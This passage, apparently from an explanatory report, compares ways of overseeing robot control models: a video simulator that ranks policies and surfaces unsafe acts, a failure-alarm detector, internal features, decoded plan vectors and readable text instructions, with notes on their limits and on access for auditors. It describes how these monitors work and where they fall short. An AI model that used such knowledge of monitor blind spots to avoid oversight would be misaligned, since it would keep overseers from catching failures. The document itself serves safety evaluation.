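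The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately and predicted which scene changes would hurt performance most. The researchers used an image editor to add toys, change the background or replace the object, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most, with an MMRV of 0.06. The videos also showed why unfamiliar objects caused failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a familiar banana instead. But all the policies did so badly with unfamiliar objects that they were hard to rank.

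The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, so the simulator is better at comparing two versions of a robot than at estimating how often either will fail. The failure rate usually matters more for a safety decision.

The search for unsafe behaviour focuses on cases that a text filter can't judge. A filter could reject an instruction to pour bleach on a laptop, with no need for simulation. "Pick up the bottle" is harmless as a sentence, but the scene might contain several bottles, one of them dangerous. In other scenarios, the only free space on a counter is next to someone's hand, or the robot should hold a knife by the handle. A language model generated the scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded those that had no hazard or whose answer was obvious from the text or the image alone. Some of the unsafe behaviour in the videos also occurred when the researchers recreated the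 scenes with real robots.

Finding no failures would prove much less. Eight seconds is too short for a robot to forget an earlier warning, and contact between objects is among the hardest things for video models to get right. Even the real trials would total only about three and a half hours if each lasted eight seconds, which is far too little to show that dangerous failures are rare.

### Comparison with a text interface

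| Tool | What it can reveal | When | Who can use it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text instruction | A wrong object or step, if the words name it | Before each step | Anyone who reads the language | Still readable, but its link to the movement needs new tests |
| Failure alarm | An attempt that is likely to fail | During the attempt, sometimes at its start | Anyone can respond; setting it up requires internal access | New recordings, training and threshold |
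| Internal features | Concepts, memorised movements | Mostly in the laboratory | Specialists with the model's weights | New search and labels |
| Decoded vector | A plan in words | Before or during movement | Anyone can read it; developers must build the decoder | New decoder, or at least new tests |
| Video simulator | Failures and unsafe acts in the tested scenes | Before deployment | Developers run it; anyone can watch the videos | Same simulator, new runs |

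A text instruction is the only one of these that a layperson could understand and veto before the arm moves, without any preparation by specialists. The failure alarm covers information missing from the text, since the instruction "pick up the plate" is the same whether the grip is firm or slipping.

Text and simulation do best in the last column. SAFE needed separate detectors for two versions of the same model because their internal features differed, and a retrained Helix could use a new vector code that an old decoder would misread. Training a SAFE detector takes less than a minute, but its real-robot data came from 780 attempts, half of them failures. The Veo simulator, by contrast, tested eight versions of a policy without modification.

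Access is another obstacle. If a robot runs on a company's cloud service, its owner may receive only the actions. The owner then can't install a failure alarm or look for features unless the company also provides the network's internal activity. Outside auditors would have the same problem.

### The motor policy beneath a text planner

These tools can also be used on robots that have a readable interface. SAFE's developers tested their failure detector on π0, which is also Hi Robot's motor policy, so an engineer could run a failure detector beneath Hi Robot's planner. The planner's sentence would show which plate the robot was supposed to take, and the detector could warn that the grip was failing.

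Google's sample code for ER 2 always returns "success" to the planner. A developer could return the alarm's failure score instead, and the planner could then order another attempt or ask for help. The alarm's threshold would have to be calibrated on runs with the planner's own instructions, because a threshold from other tasks may not be accurate for them. The simulator could also test the planner and motor policy as a pair, by giving the policy each sentence the planner is likely to write, in scenes where obeying it carelessly would hurt someone.
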